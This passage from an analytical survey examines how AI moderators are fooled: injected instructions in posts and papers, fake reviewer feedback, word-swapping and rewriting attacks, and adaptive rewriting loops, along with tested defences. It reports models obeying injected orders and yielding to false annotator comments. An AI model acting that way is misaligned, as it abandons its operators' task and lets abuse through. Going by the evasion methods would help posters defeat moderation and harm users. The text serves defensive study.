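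A plain order to disregard the earlier instructions also worked, beating one of the more elaborate techniques on every model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, shows it doing slightly better than the revising program against Llama-3.2-3B, at 60.1 per cent to 58.2. In that paper, attacks were considerably more effective in the system prompt, where the operator's instructions go, than in the content. A poster can't edit the system prompt, so if the overall rates include both routes, they overstate what a poster could achieve.

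Some researchers have tried the technique on peer review by hiding instructions in white or very small type in the papers they submitted, hoping that a language model would read them and recommend acceptance. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this and similar cases in *LongPIBench*. They generated 100 documents for each task and counted how often a model rated a paper 8 or 9 out of 9, shortlisted a job applicant or approved a change to a computer program. The table gives the range for five small open models.

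| Verdict sought | No added text | Plain instruction | Instruction that claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating for a paper | 2–4% | 77–100% | 92–100% |
| Shortlisting of an applicant | 5–7% | 85–100% | 95–100% |
| Approval of a code change | 9–13% | 34–57% | 87–91% |

Text worked best when it was attributed to someone with the authority to decide, such as the conference's organisers or a senior engineer. Text that imitated the end of the task worked about as well as a plain instruction, which suggests that these models were too poor at recognising where the task ended for a fake ending to make much difference.

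These rates may not carry over to moderation. A post that calls for people to be driven out of town clearly contradicts an instruction to approve it, whereas a mediocre paper doesn't clearly contradict a request for a high score. Safety training may also make a model more cautious about approving hateful text than about overrating a paper. But an instruction makes up a much larger share of a short post than of a long paper, which may make it more effective. It is hard to say which of these differences matters most without tests on real moderation prompts.

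### Larger and newer models

Newer commercial models are not reliably safer. Geng and colleagues asked ten models questions about short passages that each contained an instruction to do something else, such as recommend a product or claim that the service had failed. GPT-4o, from 2024, followed the instruction 92 per cent of the time. Among models from 2025, the rate was 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 70 per cent for GPT-5 and 31 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The companies have all since released newer models.

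In this test, a model could follow the instruction and still answer the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must have done both in many of the cases where it followed the instruction. A moderator that returns only one label can't do both. It might follow such instructions less often, because obeying means abandoning the task, or more often, because the instruction asks only for a label that the task already allows.

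*Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chat services by uploading documents, each with one instruction in the middle, and asking for a summary. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored all four instructions tested, while Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four. The instruction closest to a moderation verdict told the model to describe the document as outdated and mostly useless, and five of the seven services did so.

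GPT-4o therefore looks safe in one study and very vulnerable in the other. Four instructions are too few to resolve the disagreement, and the studies used different tasks and wording. Lian and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on its public website, where it may have had protections that the model lacks when a company connects to it directly, so a platform that builds its own moderator can't assume it will get the same results.

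### Attempts on live systems

Scammers have already tried to influence automated reviewers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. In hidden text on the page, the scammers told an AI ad checker that a compliance team had already validated the ad. Unit 42 found the page in December 2025 and believes it is the first reported case of its kind. The company sells protection against such attacks, but it says it knows of no confirmed case in which one succeeded against an ad checker in actual use.

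Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often social media posts contain embedded instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a collection of two to three billion web pages a month for such instructions. The search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media.

Instructions collected from the web may also work less often than those written for experiments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that smaller models complied with them at most 8 per cent of the time when given the pages as plain text. The people who wrote those pages presumably didn't know which model would read them or what its task would be. A poster who targets one platform knows the task and can see whether the post stays up.

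A poster may be unable to hide the instruction from readers, because an ordinary post usually offers fewer ways to hide text than a web page does. Readers who notice a paragraph addressed to the moderator have a good reason to report the post.

### Marking, training, labels and screening

The easiest defence is to mark the post as data, for example by placing it in a labelled field and telling the model to judge the field's contents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that models complied with injected instructions less often when the input preserved a page's structure than when it was plain text. Posters can imitate the markers, so the platform also has to remove or alter any that appear in a post.

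Restricting the output to a label stops the model from passing on a link or writing a false explanation, and the platform can send anything other than a valid label for review. But it doesn't stop a post from instructing the model to answer "allowed", which is a valid label and all the poster wants. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) showed that hidden text naming an option could make models fail very simple multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are just as restricted.

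Geng and colleagues tested eight more ambitious defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Some remove suspicious text before the model reads it, one trains the model to ignore instructions in the content, and others screen the text and block anything that seems to contain an instruction. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, which include answering questions, summarising and completing code. None of the tasks is moderation. The score without an attack is out of 100.

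| Defence | Method | Score without an attack | Success of a fixed instruction | Success of a revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes text | 74 | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes text | 63 | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes text | 74 | 50% | 92% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model | 58 | 4% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | Screens | 55 | 26% | 45% |
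| PromptGuard | Screens | 66 | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | Screens | 15 | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | Screens | 72 | 27% | 79% |

For the last column, a second language model rewrote each instruction in ten styles. If none worked, it kept revising them, making the text subtler when the defence had detected it and more forceful when the model under attack had not followed it. PISanitizer stops most attacks that use the fixed instruction without impairing ordinary work, but it fails against most revised ones. A poster would need many attempts to imitate this process, so the rates for the fixed instruction may be closer to what a casual poster could achieve.

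Training the model gave the best balance of the methods tested, but SecAlign++ did noticeably worse on ordinary tasks. The protection from training may also depend on the length of the text. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, another model trained to resist embedded instructions, had success rates near zero in earlier tests, which used texts of tens to a few hundred tokens. On Liu and colleagues' generated papers, which were far longer, one attack worked every time. Most posts are closer in length to the texts in the earlier tests, but if the moderator also receives the thread or a linked article, it has much more text to process and there are more places where an instruction could appear.

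How well a screening tool works depends heavily on which instructions it has learned to recognise. All four tools reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on an older set of tasks, Open-Prompt-Injection, but only Attention Tracker did so on the newer ones, and it did this by blocking most ordinary text as well. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) likewise found that ready-made detectors performed poorly, and one caught only instructions to ignore what came before. Detectors trained for the purpose did well but also flagged some harmless text, and changing the mix of training data to reduce these false alarms made them miss more attacks.

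A moderation system can handle false alarms more easily than a chatbot because it can send a flagged post to a human reviewer instead of refusing to process it. Reviewers would still receive some innocent posts, including those that discuss the technique. Unit 42's article, for example, begins with a request that AI agents treat its contents as educational and not follow the commands it reproduces. A screener that looks for text addressed to language models would probably flag that warning along with the attacks.

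A platform can also have several models vote on each post. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, embedded instructions succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time against three models, 26.8 per cent against five and 19.3 per cent against seven. Voting helps only when the instruction fails on most of the models, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that instructions developed on one open model worked on another 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Seven verdicts also cost several times as much as one, a serious drawback for a platform that already limits how many posts reach its language model.

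### False claims without an instruction

Most of these defences look for instructions, so they tend to miss added text that merely makes a false claim. Geng and colleagues tested this by planting wrong information in texts that a model used to answer questions. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81 per cent of the time. PISanitizer reduced this to 67 per cent, SecAlign++ to 58 per cent and DataSentinel to 44 per cent, while PromptArmor and PIGuard made practically no difference. Only Attention Tracker stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked all the ordinary questions.

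This matters for moderation because context often decides whether a post breaks a rule. A poster could add that the sentence about snarvels comes from a play, or that he is a northerner himself. Many such claims are true, and a moderator that ignored them would remove posts that quote abuse to condemn it. But the model usually can't check whether a claim is true. Geng and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people through plausible lies.

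### Fabricated feedback from a reviewer

A false claim can influence a model even more if it seems to come from a human reviewer. In some moderation systems, the language model gives a first verdict, a human reviewer comments on it, and the model decides again. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong comments using posts from two hate speech datasets, SBIC and IHC. They told each model that an annotator had reached the opposite of the correct verdict. Some comments simply disagreed. Others proposed a different threshold for hatefulness, gave a plausible reason specific to the post, or did both.

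The table shows the results on SBIC for the type of comment that did the most damage to each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Hateful posts judged correctly | Harmless posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% → 63.4% | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% → 43.7% | 89% → 54% | 80% → 34% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% → 37.6% | 83% → 34% | 89% → 41% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% → 45.1% | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |
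| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% → 22.3% | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% → 4.2% | 75% → 1% | 71% → 8% |

A moderator that guessed at random between the two labels would be right about half the time. Most of the models did worse because every comment argued for the wrong label, and a model that always agreed with the annotator would score zero. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 started with almost the same accuracy but ended with very different scores, so a platform couldn't have used an ordinary accuracy test to choose between them.

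The comments also led models to label harmless posts as violations. For most of the models, this was easier to achieve than getting hateful posts approved, and Gemma4-E4B reversed its decision on very few hateful posts. Llama-3.1-8B was easier to sway toward approving hateful posts. Larger models weren't necessarily more resistant. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the comments were added and the least accurate afterward, though much of the smallest version's apparent resistance came from its tendency to label everything hateful.

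An ordinary poster can't carry out this attack, because it requires access to the channel reviewers use to send comments. A dishonest reviewer has that access, as does anyone who takes over a reviewer's account. A poster could get similar access if the platform added the text of appeals to the model's prompt. User reports could create the opposite risk, since a group could try to get a harmless post removed by submitting false explanations of why it was hateful. Lu and colleagues presented every comment as an annotator's judgment, so their results don't show how much weight a model would give to the same argument from the poster or an angry reader.

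Telling the model to ignore the comment and judge the post afresh helped only a little in some cases. On SBIC, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22 to 44 per cent, but Gemma4-E4B's only from 47 to 50. Adding a second annotator who supported the correct verdict led both models to label nearly every hateful post correctly, but also to call most harmless posts hateful.

Training worked much better. After Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of misleading feedback, the models' accuracy on SBIC under the strongest attack was between 85 and 86 per cent, close to their accuracy without the attack. But a model that had learned to ignore all reviewers would also have done well on this test. Ignoring them would lose useful feedback. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, comments that argued for the correct verdict raised accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage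 points. A platform would therefore need to check that a model trained this way still accepts valid corrections from reviewers.

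## What happens when a language model rewrites the hateful post?

Moderators miss more abuse when a language model has worded it so that readers have to infer the hostility. This was true even of general-purpose models from 2026. But published success rates for rewritten posts are often too high, because some of the posts that get through are no longer hateful.

Researchers have tested moderators on several kinds of machine-written hate, and results for one kind are weak evidence about the others. A poster might ask a model to write a new, nasty post about northerners. Or the poster might start with "Snarvels should be driven out of this town" and run a program that swaps words, such as "chased" for "driven", until the moderator passes the post. The poster could also have a model rewrite the whole post to make the hate implicit: "Funny how peaceful this town gets whenever the northerners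 go home for a week."

### Hate written from scratch

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors recognise hate written by language models. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for favourable, neutral and hostile remarks about 34 identity groups. Some requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. After discarding refusals, they had 7,838 samples and labelled 3,641 of them hateful.

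The study ran eight detectors on the samples. Six are versions of BERT or RoBERTa trained on labelled posts. The other two, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, also return scores and don't take a written policy. The results therefore concern trained classifiers, not language-model moderators.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over hateful and harmless text, for three of the detectors. The last column gives scores on comments that people wrote on YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

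| Detector | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text | People's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on text from newer models. Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's because it raised more false alarms, not because it missed more hateful text. It correctly passed 81.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3 per cent of GPT-4's. Combined with the F1 scores and the number of samples, these figures imply that it caught about 94 per cent of GPT-3.5's hateful samples and about 98 per cent of GPT-4's.

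Swearing probably caused most of the false alarms. About 53 per cent of GPT-4's harmless samples contained profanity, often in enthusiastic praise, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's. Both jailbreaks included an instruction to swear in every sentence, and GPT-4 may have followed it more closely.

Most detectors also did better on text from the other five models than on people's comments. A model asked to write something toxic about a group tends to name it and insult it openly, which is the easiest kind of hate to detect. In a small extra test, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for harmful remarks that detectors would miss. Perspective caught only 64 per cent of the hateful results, but OpenAI's service caught 91 per cent and TweetHate 95 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a total of 22 hateful samples.

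### Changing one word at a time

Detectors did much worse when a program altered the hateful text. Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful samples that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all caught, and ran five attack programs on them. The strongest was TextFooler, which finds the words that most affect the detector's score and replaces them with near-synonyms until the detector no longer flags the text. It evaded each detector on about 97 per cent of the samples.

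TextFooler needed an average of 207 to 329 queries per sample, and the detector returned a score each time. Few posters get that much feedback from a platform. (An attacker can avoid most of the queries by practising on a local copy of the detector, but fewer of the altered posts then get past the real one.)

In one language-based attack, a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, paraphrased each sample with instructions to keep the original meaning. This got 82 to 94 per cent of the samples through with fewer than 20 queries each, but the paraphrases preserved less of the original than the other language-based attacks did.

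### Does the altered post still mean the same thing?

Three of the paper's authors checked the altered versions of 30 samples. They counted a version as equivalently hateful only if it was still hateful and targeted the same group. Between 71.4 and 100 per cent of the versions other than paraphrases passed this check, depending on the attack and the detector. Only 34.8 to 44.4 per cent of the paraphrases passed.

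Without such a check, a success rate also includes cases where the program removed the hate and the detector correctly passed the result. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which includes only altered texts that human annotators judge to have kept their meaning. Here it can be estimated by multiplying the share of samples that passed by the share of those that were still equivalently hateful.

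| Attack and detector | Passed the detector | Still equivalently hateful | Both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, Perspective | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| TextFooler, OpenAI moderation | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| TextFooler, TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% |
| Restricted TextFooler, Perspective | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| Restricted TextFooler, OpenAI moderation | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
| Restricted TextFooler, TweetHate | 95.2% | 100% | 95% |
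| Paraphrase, Perspective | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% |
| Paraphrase, OpenAI moderation | 93.9% | 44.4% | 42% |
| Paraphrase, TweetHate | 83.3% | 39.1% | 33% |

The restricted version of TextFooler could not change words that name an identity group. Detectors rely heavily on those words, so the unrestricted version often replaced them, and the result no longer attacked anyone in particular. The restriction lowered the usual success rate against all three detectors but raised the rate at which hateful text got through, so comparing only the usual success rates would wrongly suggest that the unrestricted version is more dangerous.

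Each row of the middle column is based on 30 or fewer altered texts, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the paraphrases and everything else is too large to dismiss because of the small samples. It may still reflect the limits of BLOOMZ-3B more than the effect of paraphrasing in general, since a more capable model would probably keep more of the meaning.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for human readers. The texts that TextFooler altered for Perspective scored 0.87 on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, yet more than a quarter of those checked were no longer equivalently hateful. Human ratings can also mislead if the question is badly worded. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to asking people how "similar" two sentences are, because they may rate sentences as similar just because few words differ. For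 example, "Snarvels should be driven out of this town" closely resembles "Snarvels should be driven around this town", but only the first is a threat. The paper recommends asking instead whether the meaning is preserved.

### Repeating the tests in 2026

Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study and added three newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026). They reported that the attacks still worked but some of the models no longer wrote hate on request. With the same prompts and two jailbreaks, GPT-4 produced 321 hateful samples in the original study and none in the repeat. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B, both OpenAI models from 2025, also produced none.

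Those jailbreaks had been public for some time, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to a new one. A poster can also use a more compliant model. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download, produced 1,253 hateful samples from 1,836 requests, more than any other model in the test.

GPT-5-mini labelled the new samples because the researchers couldn't label them all by hand. On the original samples, it agreed with the human labels 86 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were calling harmless texts hateful. Becker and colleagues say that detectors still do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful, so the only mistake a detector could make on its text was a false alarm.

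Repeating the attacks on the original 120 samples gave nearly the same results against Perspective and TweetHate. The replication also revealed an error in how Shen and colleagues had chosen those samples. They had used a lower cut-off for OpenAI's service when selecting hateful samples than when judging whether an altered one had passed, so six of the 120 counted as evading the service before they were altered.

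Becker and colleagues therefore drew 120 new samples with consistent cut-offs. Attack success rates against OpenAI's service and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average than with the original samples. The table gives the new results for four of the attacks, with no check on whether the altered posts kept their meaning. OpenAI had retired the service used in the original study, so the researchers tested the September 2024 version of its successor, omni-moderation.

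| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI omni-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| TextFooler | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| Restricted TextFooler | 77% | 83% | 93% |
| Paraphrase | 80% | 92% | 80% |

DeepWordBug's results here are surprising, because it had no clear effect on Perspective or omni-moderation in the tests by Yang, Malloy and colleagues. Here the program could query the detector about 100 times per sample and keep trying misspellings until one worked, which may explain part of the difference.

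Omni-moderation is somewhat harder to fool than the service it replaced. On the original samples, the restricted TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.5 to 82.5 per cent. The unrestricted version's success rate rose slightly, to 99.1 per cent, but three of the ten altered texts checked were no longer as hateful as the originals. In the same check, three of ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective kept their hateful meaning, compared with seven of ten for omni-moderation and eight of ten for TweetHate. The figures for omni-moderation and TweetHate are much higher than in the original study, but ten texts are far too few to show how often BLOOMZ-3B's paraphrases stay hateful.

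### From open to implied hate

BLOOMZ-3B was instructed to reword the text, not to make it subtler. Deliberately replacing open hostility with insinuation is a different attack, and it removes the slurs and threats that many detectors depend on.

Language models don't always refuse to rewrite hateful posts. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model directly refused only 232 times in 70,041 paraphrases, though the sentences varied in offensiveness and many may have been mild. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used two versions of Meta's Llama-3 to turn openly harmful posts into implicit ones. The smaller version often just repeated its instructions, but the larger one rewrote the posts consistently, taking under ten seconds for each.

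Hiding the hate in a post without losing it is harder. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 openly hateful tweets as implicit ones. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand and kept only the 375 that clearly preserved the hateful meaning and the target. Because they wanted a high-quality test set, they may have discarded some usable rewrites, so 37.5 per cent is probably a low estimate of GPT-4's success rate. Still, a study that ran all 1,000 through a detector and counted every undetected rewrite as a success could have greatly exaggerated the threat.

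The Llama-3 researchers add that even people may struggle to recognise deeply implicit posts as harmful. That is a drawback for a harasser, but someone trying to turn other readers against a group may be happy for the argument to pass as common sense.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested this more persuasive kind of hostility in *SoftHateBench*. They generated 4,745 posts that use reasonable-sounding arguments to blame or exclude one of 28 groups, each keeping the position of a more openly hostile version. Trained classifiers, general-purpose language models and safety models all caught fewer of the subtle posts than of the open ones, so a language model's broader knowledge evidently doesn't remove the problem.

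### Implied abuse in Chinese

*Harder to Defend*, published in May 2026, separates the effect of implied wording from that of altered characters. Kang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write toxic replies to 1,361 prompts, such as a question about sex discrimination in hiring. They then trained it further to make its replies more indirect. Finally, four smaller models altered the characters, using homophones, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji. The indirect replies are new text, not rewrites of particular posts, so the study compares sets of replies to the same prompts.

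The researchers counted a success only when a detector passed a reply that had been independently judged toxic. The table shows the share of toxic replies each system missed at each stage. The last column is an average over the four kinds of alteration.

| Moderator | First replies | More indirect replies | Indirect replies with altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (commercial service) | 84% | 90% | 92% |
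| Baidu (commercial service) | 84% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| Average | 60% | 68% | 69% |

Indirect wording raised the miss rate by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and altering the characters added only another 1.1, mostly because of homophones. The average miss rate across GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B was 64 per cent before any alteration, 68 per cent with homophones and between 64 and 65 per cent with the other three alterations.

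Changing characters can be an effective disguise in Chinese. Homophones worked well against GPT-4o when Yang, Cui and colleagues substituted them for offensive words. Kang and colleagues altered their replies after their model had learned to avoid such words, so the changes had little left to hide. Clumsy changes can make replies easier to detect. When an untrained model made the changes, GPT-5.4 missed 52 per cent of the replies, compared with 67 per cent when the characters were left alone.

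The extra training made the most difference to replies based on sarcastic or stereotyping posts. GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 60 to 83 per cent for sarcasm and from 36 to 60 per cent for stereotypes, but only from 44 to 51 per cent for direct attacks. Larger detectors didn't reliably catch more. Of the four sizes of Qwen3 tested, the second largest missed the most.

During the second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for getting a reply past a detector and, separately, for keeping it harmful, indirect and natural. With both rewards, human annotators judged 77.5 per cent of the replies toxic. When the model was rewarded only for evading the detector, that fell to 9.6 per cent, and the rest of the replies were often irrelevant or made little sense.

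Three Chinese-language annotators also rated the replies from 1 to 5. Harmfulness was still 3.97 after all three stages, so most of the abuse remained. Naturalness rose slightly, from 3.95 for the first replies to 4.20 for the indirect ones, but altering the characters reduced it to 3.59. A poster who made the hate implicit would therefore have achieved most of the extra evasion without making the text look odd.

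### Missed abuse or permitted rudeness?

The miss rates were already high without the rewriting, so it can't explain most of the misses. On five public collections of toxic Chinese posts, the same seven systems missed an average of 52 to 60 per cent. Some of these posts may be hard to judge or may not break an ordinary platform's rules. For instance, a moderator might reasonably allow one of the paper's examples of implicit toxicity, a remark that a man's keyboard is probably busier than his brain.

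The paper prints only one detection prompt, for the researchers' own detector, and it includes an instruction to label unclear text as safe. If GPT-5.4 and the other models received the same instruction, some of their misses came from following it. The main comparison also included no harmless replies, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Qwen3-8B may have missed fewer toxic replies than the much larger commercial models only because it flagged more replies of all kinds.

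The human annotators also had the advantage of seeing the prompt along with the reply, while the detectors saw only the reply. "They only hired the prettiest one" could be a complaint about an employer or a sneer at the woman who got the job, depending on what came before. A platform that gives its moderator the whole thread might catch some of the replies that these systems missed, although the study didn't test this. Su and colleagues are more open about the problem of policy, and their subtitle calls the posts "policy-compliant". If a platform's rules forbid slurs and threats but allow hostile arguments about immigration, a better model won't remove those arguments unless the platform changes its rules.

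## How much worse do moderators do when posters adapt to each rejection?

Moderators may miss about twice as many posts when the poster can revise them after each rejection. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large language models on disguised Chinese posts. The models missed an average of 38 per cent of the posts as users had written them, and 80 per cent after a program had rewritten them over twelve rounds. But the program received far more feedback than a platform gives its users. About half of its rewrites got past a moderator that had given it no feedback.

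Many of the tests in the earlier sections are static. A researcher disguises a set of posts, submits each one once and counts how many pass. Static tests are cheap and repeatable, and they give every moderator the same posts. But the posts become outdated, and *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, by Lee, Shin and colleagues, warns that a model's training data may already include them. A static test also ends at the first rejection, when a determined poster would start trying other versions.

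### Trying again without learning anything

Even a poster who learns nothing from rejections benefits from retrying. Suppose someone disguises "snarvel" differently each time, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of passing, regardless of what happened to the others. The chance that twelve versions all fail is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 72 per cent.

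Real attempts are rarely independent, because the poster is trying to get the same message past the same moderator each time. Some messages may be easy to disguise and others impossible. The table compares the simple case with one where half of the posts have a 20 per cent chance of passing at each attempt and the other half never pass.

| Attempts allowed | Every post has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none |
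|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 7 | 52% | 40% |
| 12 | 72% | 47% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |

A static test would show the same attack success rate, 10 per cent, for both moderators, but a persistent poster eventually gets almost every post past one and half of them past the other. An adaptive test also needs a comparison with blind retries, since a program that gets 72 per cent of posts through in twelve attempts may not be adapting to the rejections.

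### Twenty people against one classifier

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators wrote posts to try to make a hate speech classifier miss hate or flag something harmless. They saw immediately whether the classifier had misclassified each post and could adjust the next one. Other annotators checked the labels, so any post counted as missed hate was one that people had recognised as hateful.

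After each round of about 10,000 posts, the researchers retrained the classifier, a version of RoBERTa, on what the annotators had written. The four rounds produced DynaHate, a dataset of 41,255 posts.

| Round | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

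(The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures, but only the order shown here fits the first round's total.)

The overall error rate halved, but the miss rate for hateful posts stopped falling after the first retraining. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators were improving too. From the third round, the annotators based their posts on material from real hateful websites, and they wrote more posts with implicit hostility. The classifier missed 46 per cent of those implicitly hostile posts on average, compared with 18 per cent of threats.

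Results from the later rounds reflect more than adaptation. Half of the posts in those rounds were small edits that turned a hateful post into a harmless one or the reverse, and the annotators made these edits without live feedback. Agreement between annotators also fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the later misses may therefore be posts that reasonable people would disagree about how to label.

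DynaHate shows that a fixed test can overstate how well a classifier handles posters who adapt. The final classifier caught 95 per cent of the hateful sentences in HateCheck, a fixed test suite from 2020, but missed 32 per cent of the hateful posts in the round written to fool it. Its F1 score was 92 out of 100 on test posts from the first round and 76 on those from the fourth.

### Replacing the people with programs

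The DynaHate annotators worked over four months for £16 an hour. Language models can now do similar work much more cheaply. In *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024), simulated users passed information to each other, such as a number or an offer of an illegal pet, while another model supervised them. When the supervisor noticed a breach, it stopped the conversation and gave its reason. The simulated users then used a record of past failures to revise how they spoke. They also kept separate notes on how to be understood, because avoiding detection and getting the message across can require different wording.

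Both evasion and accuracy improved over the rounds. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) extended the method with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies, combines them and makes further changes. The work was partly about how people speak under censorship, and the supervisor was part of the simulation, so the results are little evidence of how often a real moderator would miss such posts.

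### How EvoHarmBench works

Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, applied a similar loop to posts from real platforms. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service sites. Each had escaped moderation until a user reported it. A language model selected posts that appeared to be disguised, and five professional moderators recorded what each one meant and how its writer had hidden the meaning. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that directs users to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

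The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 groups of posts with similar meanings and disguises. They limited each group to 25 posts so that common patterns wouldn't dominate the results. This meant splitting large groups, so the 229 groups represent only 47 distinct patterns. All 42 groups of abusive posts come from three patterns.

The program looks for a single strategy, a set of written instructions for rewriting, that works on a whole group of posts. In each round, a rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the group. The moderator under test gives a verdict on each rewrite, with a short reason. A comparison model then rates from 1 to 5 how well each rewrite preserves the original's harmful meaning.

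A reflection model receives all of these results. If the moderator is seeing through the rewrites, it drafts a strategy with more disguise. If the rewrites have become incomprehensible, it drafts one that preserves more of the meaning. The program adopts the new strategy only if it scores higher than the current one on the same posts. The score of strategy *s* on a group of posts *X* is

Score(s; X) = (1 / |X|) × Σ bₓcₓ

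where |X| is the number of posts in the group and the sum runs over all of them. For each post, bₓ is 1 if the rewrite passes the moderator and 0 if it doesn't. The readability score cₓ is the comparison model's rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so a rating of 3 becomes 0.5.

If the moderator blocks one rewrite in a group of four posts and passes the other three, which have ratings of 5, 3 and 2, the strategy's score is (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.44. As in Fillies and colleagues' formula for code words, a post that fails on either count scores zero.

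For the published results, the researchers count a rewrite as a success if it passes and has a readability score of at least 0.5. Two of the four rewrites meet this standard, so the success rate is 50 per cent. It would be 75 per cent if readability didn't count.

### What twelve rounds of rewriting did

The table gives the miss rate for the posts as users wrote them, followed by the success rate after twelve rounds. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did all the rewriting, comparing and reflecting.

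| Moderator | Posts as users wrote them | After rewriting, all categories | After rewriting, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
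| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

Six small models did worse, averaging 91.2 per cent after rewriting, even though three of them had extra training on a platform's own moderation data.

Posters' success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so they could gain much of the benefit in far fewer than twelve rounds. The most vulnerable of the 229 groups consisted of posts that steered readers to outside social media accounts. The moderators caught every original in that group but missed an average of 94 per cent of the rewrites.

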